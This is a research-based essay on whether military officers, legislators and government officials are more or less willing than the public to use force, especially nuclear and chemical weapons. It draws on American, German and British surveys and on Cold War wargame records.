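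Combat is a special case because soldiers do not usually choose whether to face it. In their draft, Horowitz and Stam cite the only evidence they knew of, from the India–Pakistan war of the late 1940s, which suggested that exposure to combat was close to random among people who had joined the military. They also used a long-running study of Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1965. By 1982, those who had deployed to Vietnam were significantly more sceptical of an active American foreign policy than those who had served elsewhere. Both groups had been in the military, so the difference more likely comes from the war than from the decision to enlist.

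A more recent survey is consistent with this. The political scientist Endicott asked 999 American civilians and 200 veterans, most of whom had been enlisted soldiers, about issues such as using foreign aid instead of military force. According to PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure the less hawkish*, the veterans tended to be more hawkish than the civilians, but less so the more combat they had experienced. Endicott asked about five experiences, including exchanging gunfire and witnessing the death of fellow soldiers. About 43% of the veterans (roughly 86 people) had experienced none of them, and 21% (roughly 42) had experienced all five. The margin of error on a difference between groups that small is about 18 points, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

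Horowitz and Stam describe a 1990 survey of retired American officers by Gregory Brunk and colleagues. Officers who had been in combat were more restrictive than those who had not about when they thought force was appropriate, but they were also less sensitive to risk. Such an officer might need a lot of persuading to support a war, then accept dangerous operations once it had begun.

### From opinions to advice

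In a democracy, officers' opinions affect a war mainly through the advice they give civilian leaders. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, points out that most studies of whether public preferences influence foreign policy focus on elected politicians and overlook the unelected officials who formulate policy. This matters because officers are supposed to give professional advice and leave the politics to others. If they adjust their advice to the polls, their support for a popular war partly reflects public opinion and gives a president less independent confirmation than it seems to.

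Officers sometimes hold a position that the public rejects. *Polarization versus professionalism* describes parallel survey experiments about sending troops into domestic unrest, conducted with military officers and more than 800 American voters. The officers followed the norms of their profession even where these differed from public attitudes. Longer-serving officers held these views most strongly, while veterans and military families did not share them. Either service teaches the norms, or officers who accept them stay longer.

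The finding is also a reason not to use veterans as a substitute for serving officers. Most veterans were never officers, and those who were may drop a professional norm when they leave the military. Endicott's hawkish veterans are therefore weak evidence of what a serving general would recommend.

How hard officers press their advice also matters. *Twice the Citizen* argues that officers who consider the military superior to civilian society are more likely to favour actions that weaken civilian control, such as bypassing civilian leaders to appeal to the public or insisting that leaders heed their preferences. Such officers could use these methods to block a reckless war or to demand a larger one.

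Recent surveys have often asked about domestic politics instead of war abroad. For example, *Officers and Civilians* (Garnett, Leuprecht and Caal-Lam, 2025) compared over 1,000 graduates of Canada's military colleges with the general population on issues of democratic life. Claims about officers and force therefore still rely heavily on the 1998–99 survey, though its youngest officers have now left the military or are approaching retirement.

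### Where officers are more hawkish

American officers are less willing to start a war than civilian elites who have not served, especially for humanitarian aims, and they are less attracted to limited strikes. Survey evidence and the historical record both support this, though the survey is old. The comparison with the public is less certain. The veterans in Endicott's study were more hawkish than other Americans, but few had been in a position to advise on a war.

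Officers are more hawkish than civilians about how much force to use. Betts's study of Cold War officers, Feaver and Gelpi's survey, and the record of governments with many veterans all support this, although the last may partly reflect which disputes those governments entered. Officers also tend to see more military threats and to want larger forces to meet them, which can make war more or less likely depending on how other states react.

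None of this evidence shows that officers would remain cautious about starting wars if civilians could no longer punish them for failure, and Sechser's results suggest they might not. The evidence also gives little reason to expect officers to argue for less force once a major war has begun.

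## Who is more willing to use nuclear or chemical weapons?

Researchers asked legislators and citizens in Germany and Britain the same questions about nuclear weapons, and in both countries the legislators were less willing to use them. This difference is clearer than any in the evidence on conventional force, where officers can look hawkish or dovish depending on the question. It is less certain how large the difference is and whether it extends to the people who would decide whether to use these weapons.

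The research began with the American public, after two experiments found that many Americans would accept a nuclear strike.

### How military advantage changes Americans' answers

For *Atomic Aversion*, Press and colleagues asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory in Syria. According to Washington Monthly's *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011), written before the final article came out, they varied only the strikes' chances of success across randomly selected groups. One group read that the two strikes were equally likely to succeed. Another read that the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional strike 70%, and a further group read that the difference was wider still.

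When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective, a relatively small share of respondents preferred the nuclear one. A small majority preferred it when it was 90% effective and the conventional strike was 70% effective. Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* reports support of 55.7% in that version and 77.2% in the version with the widest gap in effectiveness.

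When the nuclear strike's advantage was largest, 77.2% of respondents supported it, so at most 22.8% can have held to a nuclear taboo. The true share was probably smaller, because most of those who still chose conventional weapons gave a practical reason. They worried that using nuclear weapons first would set a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the American public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness.

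Civilian deaths reduced support for a nuclear strike but did not end it. In another experiment about attacking the same laboratory, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one but would kill about 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100. Thirty-nine per cent of participants still preferred the nuclear strike, and 52% said they would approve if they learned of it afterwards. Daryl Press told Pacific Standard that he had expected much stronger resistance.

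### The Iran scenario

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) by making the target a city. Polls had suggested that Americans were turning against the bombing of Hiroshima. In August 1945, 85% approved of Truman's decision, but by 2015 only 46% thought it had been the right thing to do. Sagan and Valentino objected that poll respondents never had to choose, as Truman did, between killing Japanese civilians and losing American soldiers in an invasion.

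Sagan and Valentino therefore recreated that choice in a modern war, as Parker (2017) describes in *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. In the story, the war had already killed more than 10,000 Americans, and the invasion would probably kill another 20,000, according to War on the Rocks. The three alternatives to invasion were a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, one that would kill 2 million, and a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

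Respondents preferred both the nuclear and the conventional attack that killed 100,000 to the invasion, but they preferred the invasion to a nuclear attack that killed 2 million. Still, at least 59% approved of the president's decision in each of the three cases, and approval was highest for the conventional attack. Raising the nuclear attack's death toll twentyfold hardly affected approval, and about 60% approved of killing 2 million Iranians. Approval is the more relevant figure for a president who wants to know whether a strike would cause a backlash.

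Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to back the nuclear strike. Women supported it as much as men did, and in some scenarios more, although women are more dovish in most polls about war. A large majority of those who favoured the strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government.

Sagan and Valentino consider their experiment a conservative test, since a news story cannot recreate the urgency that Americans felt in 1945. But the experiment could also overstate support for a strike, because the deaths were imaginary and respondents did not have to see the results or live with having ordered it.

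### How stable are the public's answers?

Later experiments suggest that much of this support changes easily. Scientific American reports that answers to a newer version of the Iran scenario varied a lot with how the researchers presented the options. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that Americans were less supportive of a nuclear strike after reading vivid descriptions of its effects or reading that the enemy might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Respondents were more willing to support an attack the president had decided on than to choose one themselves, according to the summary by the War Prevention Initiative, a peace organisation. Sagan and Valentino's results on preference and approval show the same difference.

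*Atomic responsiveness*, by Smetana and colleagues, reviews other studies with similar findings. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that reminding respondents of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians reduced support for bombing an Iranian city. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found low support for nuclear strikes on North Korea among Japanese, South Korean and American citizens, even in retaliation. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino's 2025 follow-up presents competing hawkish and dovish arguments. This is closer to how people would hear about a real crisis.

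The public's answers depend so much on the scenario that a difference between a survey of legislators and an American poll about Iran is not reliable evidence of an elite–public gap. Press and colleagues had no paired comparison of the two groups in 2013 when they suggested that elites "may not differ dramatically from the general public". The first large tests of that suggestion came from Europe.

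### German citizens and members of the Bundestag

The United States keeps about 20 nuclear bombs at an air base in Büchel, Germany, for German pilots to carry in a war. In 2020, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked members of the German parliament and ordinary Germans when these bombs should be used. They published the results in *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (2021) and *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022).

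The polling company YouGov invited all 709 members of the Bundestag and kept telephoning those who had not replied until about a hundred had taken part. The 101 participants roughly matched the chamber by party, sex and region. In October, about three months after the last legislator answered, YouGov asked the same questions of 2,020 adults who were broadly representative of the population.

Respondents imagined a war between NATO and Russia in the Baltic states. They then rated four statements about using the bombs, on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". The four uses were:

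- an explosion over an unpopulated area, as a warning to stop a Russian invasion
- a strike on Russian military units to gain an advantage
- an explosion over an unpopulated area in reply to a similar Russian explosion
- a strike on Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, after a Russian nuclear strike on NATO troops

Most people in both samples opposed all four uses of the bombs, and "strongly disagree" was the most common answer each time. On average, 7% of legislators and 14% of the public agreed with using them. Support was highest for answering a Russian demonstration with another demonstration, at 13% among legislators and 18% among the public.

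The table gives the gap in three ways. The shares who agreed and disagreed come from the 2021 article. The figures for people with an opinion exclude everyone else, mostly "don't knows". The margins of error are calculated as if both groups were simple random samples.

| Use of the bombs | Legislators | Public | Gap in points, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four scenarios: agree | 7% | 14% | −7 (±5) |
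| Average of four scenarios: disagree | 77% | 58% | +19 (±8) |
| Average of four scenarios: agree, among those with an opinion | 8% | 19% | −11 (±6) |
| Reply to a Russian demonstration: agree | 13% | 18% | −5 (±7) |
| Reply to a Russian demonstration: disagree | 71% | 54% | +17 (±9) |

The legislators were less willing than the public on every measure, by 5 to 19 points. On average, about 28% of the public had no opinion, compared with 16% of legislators. If undecided citizens would split as the decided ones did, the best estimate is the 11-point gap. If war made most undecided citizens rally behind the government, the real gap could be much larger. The 5-point gap in agreement with a reply to a Russian demonstration is within the margin of error, so the legislators might be as willing as the public on that question.

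How researchers treat people with no opinion can change whether legislators and the public appear to differ. In the 2021 article, 53% of legislators and 37% of the public agreed that the bombs give Germany political weight within NATO. *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*, Onderco and Smetana's summary of the later article, reports that legislators are only slightly more convinced of this than the public, a difference that is not significant. Leaving out people with no opinion could explain the smaller gap, since it makes the shares 54% and 48%.

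The legislators were less willing than the public to use the bombs, but not because of a general dislike of nuclear weapons. They were more likely to believe that the bombs deter nuclear attacks on NATO (57% against 34%) and to say that the United States should not withdraw them under any circumstances (42% against 25%). Wanting to keep the bombs while being reluctant to use them is coherent if the bombs deter Russia even when there is only a small chance that anyone would use them, but a Russian government that had seen the survey might put that chance very low.

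### Could party, sex or age explain the German gap?

Party is unlikely to explain the gap between legislators and the public. Both legislators and voters split along party lines over whether the bombs are useful and whether they should leave Germany, but opposition to using them crossed party lines. The sample of legislators resembled the Bundestag, where parties hold seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so the mix of parties could not have differed much between legislators and voters. The party preferences of people who do not vote differed more from that mix.

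Sex and age probably do not explain the gap either. The Bundestag has more men than women, and men are more hawkish in most polls on war, so its sex ratio should make it more willing to use nuclear weapons, if it has any effect. In the Iran experiment, men and women hardly differed. Older Americans were more supportive of the strike, so an older parliament should also be more willing. These American patterns may not hold in Germany, but there is no obvious reason they would reverse. Adjusting for sex and age would therefore be more likely to leave the gap unchanged or widen it than to remove it.

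Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Legislators are much more likely than the public to be graduates, and people with more schooling may know more about what nuclear weapons do. Smetana and Onderco could record only the legislators' party, sex and region, so they could not compare legislators with similarly educated citizens.

Two features of the survey limit how well it applies to a war today. First, the answers date from 2020. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed German attitudes to nuclear weapons, although they have since begun to return to their older anti-nuclear pattern, according to War on the Rocks. Second, none of the scenarios involved an attack on Germany itself. Smetana and Onderco left it out as not credible in the near future, but they accept that it might have produced more support. The German government, not parliament, would also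 make the decision, together with the Americans. Smetana and Onderco argue that ministers probably think like legislators because most of them are career politicians too. That is reasonable for peacetime opinions, but ministers in a war would also have secret intelligence and direct contact with an allied president.

### British MPs and chemical weapons

*Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) makes a similar comparison in Britain and adds chemical weapons. The researchers gave a hypothetical scenario to representative samples of citizens and members of parliament, and registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose hypotheses after seeing the answers. MPs were significantly more averse than the public to both nuclear and chemical strikes. The result therefore holds in a country with its own nuclear weapons, where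 the question is less remote than in Germany.

The British gap is unlikely to be trivial, because it is statistically significant and a survey of so few MPs can only detect a large gap. With 103 MPs, as in *Atomic responsiveness*, and 1,000 citizens, a gap has to reach about 7 points to be significant when support is near 15%, and about 10 points when it is near 50%. *Atomic responsiveness* also cites the British survey as evidence that elites remain strongly averse to nuclear weapons even when a nuclear strike would bring major military advantages. Among Americans, this kind of advantage produced majority support.

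Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in *The lesser evil*, surveyed 2,350 American and British citizens and found them more averse to chemical than to nuclear strikes, although they knew that nuclear weapons do more damage. People may be responding to the weapon's label as well as its consequences. Almost every country has signed a treaty that bans possessing chemical weapons, while Britain and the United States spend billions on their nuclear forces and describe them as essential to their security.

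MPs were more averse than the public to chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones. Fear of nuclear retaliation alone would give them no special reason to oppose chemical weapons, which carry much less risk of destroying the country. Their caution seems to extend to weapons that governments have agreed to treat as off limits. The comparison can't show whether MPs care about the rules themselves or about the diplomatic consequences of breaking them.

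If few citizens support a chemical strike, MPs' support cannot be many points lower. A smaller gap between citizens and MPs on chemical strikes than on nuclear strikes would therefore not by itself mean that MPs object less strongly to chemical weapons.

### Legislators, officials and a nuclear strike on Iran

Government employees seem to be more willing than legislators to recommend a nuclear strike. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana and colleagues asked MPs and British and American government employees to imagine that Iran had attacked their country's bases with missiles carrying nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of its troops and 6,100 local civilians. In the scenario, their president or prime minister had publicly threatened a devastating nuclear response to such an attack. Some respondents read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it.

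The table shows how many said they would be likely to advise a nuclear strike.

| Respondents | Public opposed | Public in favour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British MPs | 19% | 35% | +16 points |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% | +16 points |
| American government employees | 34% | 57% | +23 points |

These figures are far higher than the 7% of German legislators who agreed with using nuclear weapons. The British MPs were advising a leader who had already made a threat, after a chemical attack that had killed thousands, and Iran, unlike Russia in the Baltic scenarios, could not reply with nuclear weapons. The questions also differed, so the comparison does not show that German legislators are more restrained than British ones. Still, about a third of the MPs would have recommended a nuclear strike if they thought the public wanted it, which suggests that it is too simple to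 describe legislators as averse to nuclear weapons.

A majority of American government employees would have done so. They were not recruited from senior posts, but restraint among legislators may not extend to everyone in government. The result can't be compared directly with the 60% in Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario, because that group approved of destroying a city, while the government employees were advising on strikes against military sites.

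Nationality explains part of the difference between the two groups of employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that Britain's smaller arsenal, a stronger nuclear taboo or less concern about the Middle East may have made British respondents more cautious. They also cite Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, who found the British public less supportive of nuclear use than the American, French and Israeli publics. An American official who is more willing to use nuclear weapons than a British MP might therefore still be more cautious than the average American.

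In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana and colleagues found no consistent relationship between age or sex and the answers of MPs and government employees. If the same is true of the British public, the high proportion of older men in parliament cannot explain much of the gap between MPs and citizens.

### Americans with military experience

Military experience seems to raise approval of conventional strikes and lower approval of nuclear ones. Koch and Wells found this pattern in experiments they ran in 2018 on a representative sample of Americans, according to the War Prevention Initiative's summary.

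One possible reason is that people who have served have more confidence in conventional weapons, so a nuclear weapon seems to add less. They may also have learned more about the effects of nuclear weapons and the law on targeting. The finding is tentative because veterans are a small part of any representative sample. Fewer than 100 of 1,000 American adults are likely to have served, and Koch and Wells divided their respondents between several versions of each scenario.

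A larger comparison found almost no difference. In the Human Security Lab's 2024 survey, 83% of both the military-trained sample and the general population said that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legally permissible, according to UMass Amherst, which hosts the lab. In the military-trained sample, 55% supported stricter conditions for launching nuclear weapons, compared with 56% of the general population.

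This similarity could hide a difference, because the two samples differed in sex, age and party. The military sample was 90% male, compared with 48% of the general population, and 47% were 65 or older, compared with 21%. Republicans made up 48% of the military sample and 38% of the general one. In the Iran experiment, older people and Republicans were more willing to use nuclear weapons. If Republicans were, for example, 20 points less likely to want stricter conditions, the extra Republicans alone would lower the military figure by 2 points. Veterans may therefore be somewhat more restrained than civilians of the same age and party, which would fit Koch and Wells's result. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the data would not settle the question even after adjustment.

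People's opinions about the law also don't reliably predict whether they would obey an order. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports the lab's June 2025 survey of 750 American veterans and serving personnel. Asked to imagine an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city, 44% said they would comply and 42% that they would refuse. The other 14% often wrote that it would depend, for instance, on whether the enemy had used nuclear weapons first, or that they would demand more information or protest to their superiors. Only 21% wanted a policy of never using nuclear weapons.

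The survey had no civilian sample, so we can't tell whether soldiers are more obedient than civilians. Still, the 44% is much higher than the share in the 2024 survey who might have accepted such a strike as lawful, which was at most 17%. The two surveys had different participants and questions, and some respondents may have meant that they would obey an order they considered wrong. That possibility matters more for the officers who carry out strikes than for the politicians who order them.

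### Which countries and elites are missing

The direct comparisons between the public and elites come from two European democracies, where the elites studied are legislators. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) extends the question to national security elites. In most countries that own nuclear weapons, researchers have surveyed the public but not the people in charge.

Russia is the most serious omission. According to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 28% of Russians surveyed in 2021 and 29% in 2024 said they would agree with their government's decision to strike NATO with nuclear weapons in a fictional Baltic conflict. About 72% rejected a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine. If Russian officials were as cautious relative to their public as German legislators are, very few would support a strike.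 But the gap in Germany may come from parliamentary politics, a free press or decades of anti-nuclear protest, which Russian generals have not experienced in the same way.

The debate about China also relies on what is known about its citizens and culture. Many scholars have regarded China as the strongest case for the nuclear taboo, and some have pointed to a Confucian tradition of restraint that shapes both its leaders and its citizens. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *China's Nuclear Taboo Isn't as Strong as It Seems* disputes that view. Dill, Sagan and Valentino's work on France and Israel covers the public. Smetana and colleagues say their findings should be tested in France, Israel, other nuclear-armed states (including non-democratic ones), and countries under an ally's nuclear protection.

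Even in the countries researchers know best, studies are missing the elites who matter most. The president decides whether to use American nuclear weapons, with advice from a few senior officials and generals, and legislators take no part. Serving officers in nuclear commands, defence ministers and national security advisers might be more cautious than legislators because they know the plans, or less cautious because the plans have become ordinary to them.

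### Why a gap in support fits with similar responses

Kertzer found that most changes to a scenario move elites and the public by similar amounts, and the German and British results do not contradict him. Smetana and Onderco did not randomly vary the scenario, so their survey shows a gap in overall willingness between elites and the public but cannot measure whether changing the scenario would affect the two groups differently.

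German legislators and citizens may respond alike to nuclear use. In the scenario where Russia used a nuclear weapon as a warning, support for a reply in kind rose among both groups. Legislators' support rose to 13%, from an average of about 5% in the other three scenarios, and the public's rose from about 13% to 18%. The difference between these increases, 8 and 5 points, is small enough to be chance. Both groups also ranked this use of the bombs highest.

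In *Atomic responsiveness*, the three elite samples started from different levels of support but moved by similar amounts. The favourable poll raised support among MPs by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The margins for the two employee samples were about 11 points. The poll multiplied the odds of support by about 2.3 among MPs, 2.1 among British employees and 2.6 among American employees.

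But the same proportional change in odds adds fewer percentage points when support starts near zero. In *Atomic Aversion*, public support rose from 55.7% to 77.2% as the nuclear strike's advantage grew, which multiplied the odds by 2.7. If an argument multiplied the odds by the same amount among legislators who started at the German figure of 7%, their support would rise to only 17%, a gain of 10 points compared with more than 21 among the public.

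The level of support therefore matters more here than for most foreign policy questions. The odds of support would have to rise about thirteenfold to produce a majority among German legislators, and about fourfold among the British MPs who read that the public opposed a strike on Iran. A favourable opinion poll alone more than doubled those MPs' odds, so adding a strong military argument might bring them close to an even split.

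## Why are elites more cautious about nuclear weapons, and would that last in a crisis?

How long politicians and officers would keep opposing a nuclear strike in a crisis depends on why they oppose it. Those who object on moral grounds should keep objecting even when there is a good military argument for a strike. Those who fear retaliation might stop objecting in a war against a country that has no nuclear weapons. Caution based on knowing what the weapons do could last longer, provided the people with that knowledge take part in the decision.

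### Officers, strategists and the American public

Logan thinks that knowledge and attention explain much of the gap. He ran the same preregistered survey experiment on three groups of Americans: a public sample from before the war in Ukraine, another from after it began, and a group of military officers and strategists, also surveyed after it began. The war brought Russian nuclear threats and put nuclear weapons back in the news. If Logan had compared the officers and strategists only with the earlier public sample, he could have mistaken an effect of the war for an effect of their jobs.

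The public was willing to support nuclear use, but the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. A gap like the one between legislators and the public in Britain and Germany (5 to 19 points in Germany, depending on the measure) therefore also exists between American military professionals and the public. This is unexpected, because American officers in the 1998–99 survey wanted force to be decisive, but that preference apparently does not extend to nuclear weapons.

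Logan's explanation is that most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. Without settled opinions, they probably base their answers on whatever the questionnaire mentions, such as the number of American soldiers a strike would save. This would also explain why the public's answers change so much from one version of a scenario to the next. An officer who has studied fallout and the enemy's likely response will consider them even if the scenario doesn't mention them.

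Logan found evidence for this among the public. Citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons, or for whom the issue was more prominent, were less likely to support using them, and so answered more like the officers.

Unfamiliarity with nuclear weapons is common enough to matter. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 30% of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy, and 43% said the same of the weapons' effects. Respondents rated their own knowledge and were not tested, so the true figures could be quite different.

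An example with invented numbers illustrates how large a gap familiarity with nuclear policy could produce between officers and the public. Suppose 35% of citizens who are familiar with nuclear policy would support a strike, and 50% of the rest would. If 30% of the public is familiar, overall support is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 50 = 45.5%. If every officer is familiar and nothing else matters, 35% of officers support the strike and the gap is 10.5 points, which is the difference in familiarity (70 points) multiplied by the difference in support between familiar and unfamiliar citizens (15 points). If the real gap were 20 points, about half of it would need another explanation.

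It is also unclear whether knowledge makes people cautious. People who dread nuclear war may read more about it, in which case teaching the public would change little. According to the War Prevention Initiative, Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells's experiment with vivid descriptions of a strike suggests that information does cause some caution, for both moral and self-interested reasons. But reading a few paragraphs in a questionnaire is very different from a career in nuclear planning, which may also teach people to regard the weapons as ordinary tools.

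### Could the officers' background explain it?

Officers differ from the public in age, sex and party as well as knowledge. If officers lean Republican, as the military sample in the Human Security Lab's survey did, comparing them with civilians of the same party would be more likely to widen the gap than close it.

Sex should make little difference. Women in the Iran experiment were no more dovish than men, and Sagan's explanation was that protecting American soldiers outweighed their other views (Harvard Crimson, 2017). Age could account for a little of the gap, because the oldest people in public samples are more hawkish and most officers retire well before that age.

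Education is the hardest trait to rule out, as it was for the German legislators. Researchers would need to compare graduates who know the subject with graduates who don't.

If elites are cautious because of what they know, high office alone won't make someone cautious. A defence secretary who came from business a month ago might answer survey questions much as the public does, while a retired strategist with no power would answer like a serving one.

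### Is it moral conviction?

Scholars disagree about why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One school holds that leaders think using one is immoral, and the other that they fear retaliation. *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, suggests that these views lie on a spectrum, because even a leader who cares only about results has to act within what other people consider legitimate.

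If elites are more cautious about nuclear weapons because they hold stronger principles, people with military training should give stricter answers than other Americans to questions of principle. In a 2024 survey reported by UMass Amherst, veterans were no stricter about strikes on civilian areas. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since few of those veterans were strategists.

The British evidence favours moral conviction, or at least respect for rules, as the explanation for elite caution. MPs were also more averse than the public to chemical weapons, which knowledge of nuclear effects cannot explain.

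*MAD and Taboo* (Avey 2021) surveyed 320 current and former American national security officials and 1,303 international relations scholars based in the United States. Both groups were confident that the nuclear taboo restrains countries from striking first, although their confidence varied by country. Majorities also thought that nuclear weapons were useful for deterrence but doubted that an arsenal helps a government coerce others.

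An official can believe that a taboo restrains other governments without feeling bound by it, so these answers are poor evidence of personal conviction. The doubts about coercion may be more relevant, because someone who thinks nuclear weapons win few concessions has a practical reason not to use them. Avey did not put a war scenario to the officials or survey the public. He published the results in January 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave officials new reasons to reconsider their confidence.

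### What officials did in Cold War wargames

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses the records of 26 American political-military wargames from 1958 to 1972, in which players acted as governments in an invented crisis and argued about what to do. Some games had nuclear-armed opponents and others did not. Players decided against nuclear attacks, and the records include long discussions of their reasons.

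The games have a big advantage over surveys because senior political and military leaders took part. One was McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who also dealt with real nuclear crises. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, where Pauly worked on the project, he argues that survey respondents mostly consider what they would support someone else doing, while wargame players decide what to do themselves. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked during the Cuban Missile Crisis on how realistic the games had been. Still, players know that nobody will die as a result of their decisions.

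Pauly searched war game records for five reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik's (2019) review of Pauly's work, *Article Review 120*, gives the number of games in which each reason appears.

| Reason for restraint | What players were worried about | Games (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons were not needed or would not work better | 9 |
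| Reputation | Their country's standing would suffer | 8 |
| Ethics | Using the weapons would be wrong | 2 or 3 (Ludvik gives both figures) |
| Precedent | Other countries might follow the example | 1 |

Players gave deterrence as their only reason in five games and practicality as their only reason in one. They never gave any other reason alone, so the records can't show whether concern for reputation or ethics would have been enough by itself.

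Officials raised precedent only once, but it was the main worry of Americans in *Atomic Aversion* who preferred conventional weapons even when the nuclear strike was far more effective. Officials and citizens may oppose nuclear use for different reasons, so it would be risky to infer one group's motives from the other's. However, the two sets of answers are about half a century apart, which may also explain the difference.

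Ludvik has two main objections. First, Pauly's appendix describes most scenarios in only a few words, so it is hard to tell when restraint was surprising. The first game, POLEX I, appears only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, nobody would have expected a nuclear strike. Second, he considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited conflict and worried about escalation, but Pauly recorded only deterrence.

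The second objection affects the order of the top three reasons more than the overall finding. If a quarter of the 12 deterrence cases belonged in other categories, deterrence would have nine, the same number as practicality, but ethics would probably still come far behind.

A low count for ethics may also understate how much players cared about it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) studies wargaming in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. It describes analysts who had often fled or lived through the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly, and it suggests that people can make moral judgements in a game without using moral words. An official who finds a strike repugnant may well tell colleagues that it would damage the alliance, because that argument is more likely to persuade them.

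Worry about reputation also depends on other people's morals, because a country that uses a nuclear weapon loses standing only if other governments and peoples condemn it. This concern came up in eight games, so the taboo could have influenced officials who didn't share it.

Ludvik also notes that the officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This fits Logan's explanation, since the students presumably knew less. The comparison is one of the few in which elites and non-elites made decisions rather than just rating them, but the students were not representative of the public.

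The wargames suggest that officials' restraint is real but conditional. The most common reasons for it are fear of retaliation and doubt that nuclear weapons would be useful. Both would weaken in a war against a country without nuclear weapons if conventional attacks were failing.

### Public pressure for a first strike

Smetana and colleagues tested restraint in this kind of war with their first scenario, the Iranian nerve-agent attack. Respondents read about it in a mock classified memo from the director of national intelligence. The memo described a government divided over whether to reply with nuclear or conventional weapons and included the invented poll showing support for or opposition to a nuclear response.

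The favourable poll raised support for advising a nuclear strike by 16 points in both British groups and by 23 points among the American employees, though the increase among MPs fell just short of statistical significance.

These effects are large, but the two polls also differed by at least 62 points, with public support at 81% in one version and at most 19% in the other. MPs' support moved by about a quarter as much as the public's, and American employees' by a little over a third. If the relationship is proportional, a wartime rally that raised public support by 20 points would add about 5 points among MPs and 7 among American employees. That could change a cabinet's decision only if the cabinet was already closely divided.

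Seeing a poll can lower support as well as raise it. Support among the government employees who saw no poll generally fell between that of the other two groups.

Elites seem no less responsive to public opinion on nuclear weapons than on conventional force. Smetana and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments on conventional force. In those experiments, public support raised backing for strikes on Lebanon by 16 points among members of the Israeli parliament, and for naval patrols in the South China Sea by 19 points among British MPs. Lin-Greenberg found a 15-point effect among American officers asked about operations in Somalia.

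The scenario made such an effect easier to find because the leader had already publicly threatened a nuclear response. A leader who backs down after a threat can lose support at home, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. Smetana and colleagues assume that public opinion would matter much less if the threat had been vaguer or private.

Respondents also expected their leaders to follow the polls. The table shows how many thought a leader would probably prefer a nuclear strike in the Iran scenario and in one about India.

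| Respondents | Own leader, against Iran: public opposed | Own leader, against Iran: public in favour | India's prime minister, against Pakistan: public opposed | India's prime minister, against Pakistan: public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British MPs | 23% | 36% | 64% | 77% |
| British government employees | 37% | 59% | 58% | 83% |
| American government employees | 48% | 67% | 61% | 82% |

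The 13-point change in what MPs expected of their own prime minister was not statistically significant, but the changes among employees were. These expectations matter because advisers act on what they think the leader will do. Smetana and colleagues point out that someone who still opposes a strike but expects the prime minister to give way might look for allies and new arguments to prevent it, or might decide that it is too late to change the decision.

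### After the enemy has used a nuclear weapon

In the second scenario, North Korea ignored a public warning and fired two nuclear missiles, one at an American or British aircraft carrier group and the other at the South Korean port of Busan. The attack killed 4,100 troops from the respondent's country, 4,000 South Korean troops and 34,500 civilians. Respondents again chose between nuclear and conventional strikes on military sites, this time to destroy North Korea's nuclear weapons. The invented poll showed 83% of the public either supporting or opposing a nuclear response.

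The poll had less effect here, raising support for advising a nuclear strike by 9 to 11 points in all three groups. Only the change among British government employees was statistically significant.

The effect of public opinion may have been weaker partly because many respondents already favored a nuclear strike. Support for a strike was higher than in the Iran scenario, so the weaker effect does not mean that elites were more cautious. Smetana and colleagues suggest that the need to destroy North Korea's remaining weapons quickly, or to control further escalation, outweighed domestic politics. Respondents may also have felt a duty to retaliate in kind once the taboo had been broken, and most nuclear-armed states' plans are closer to retaliation than to first use.

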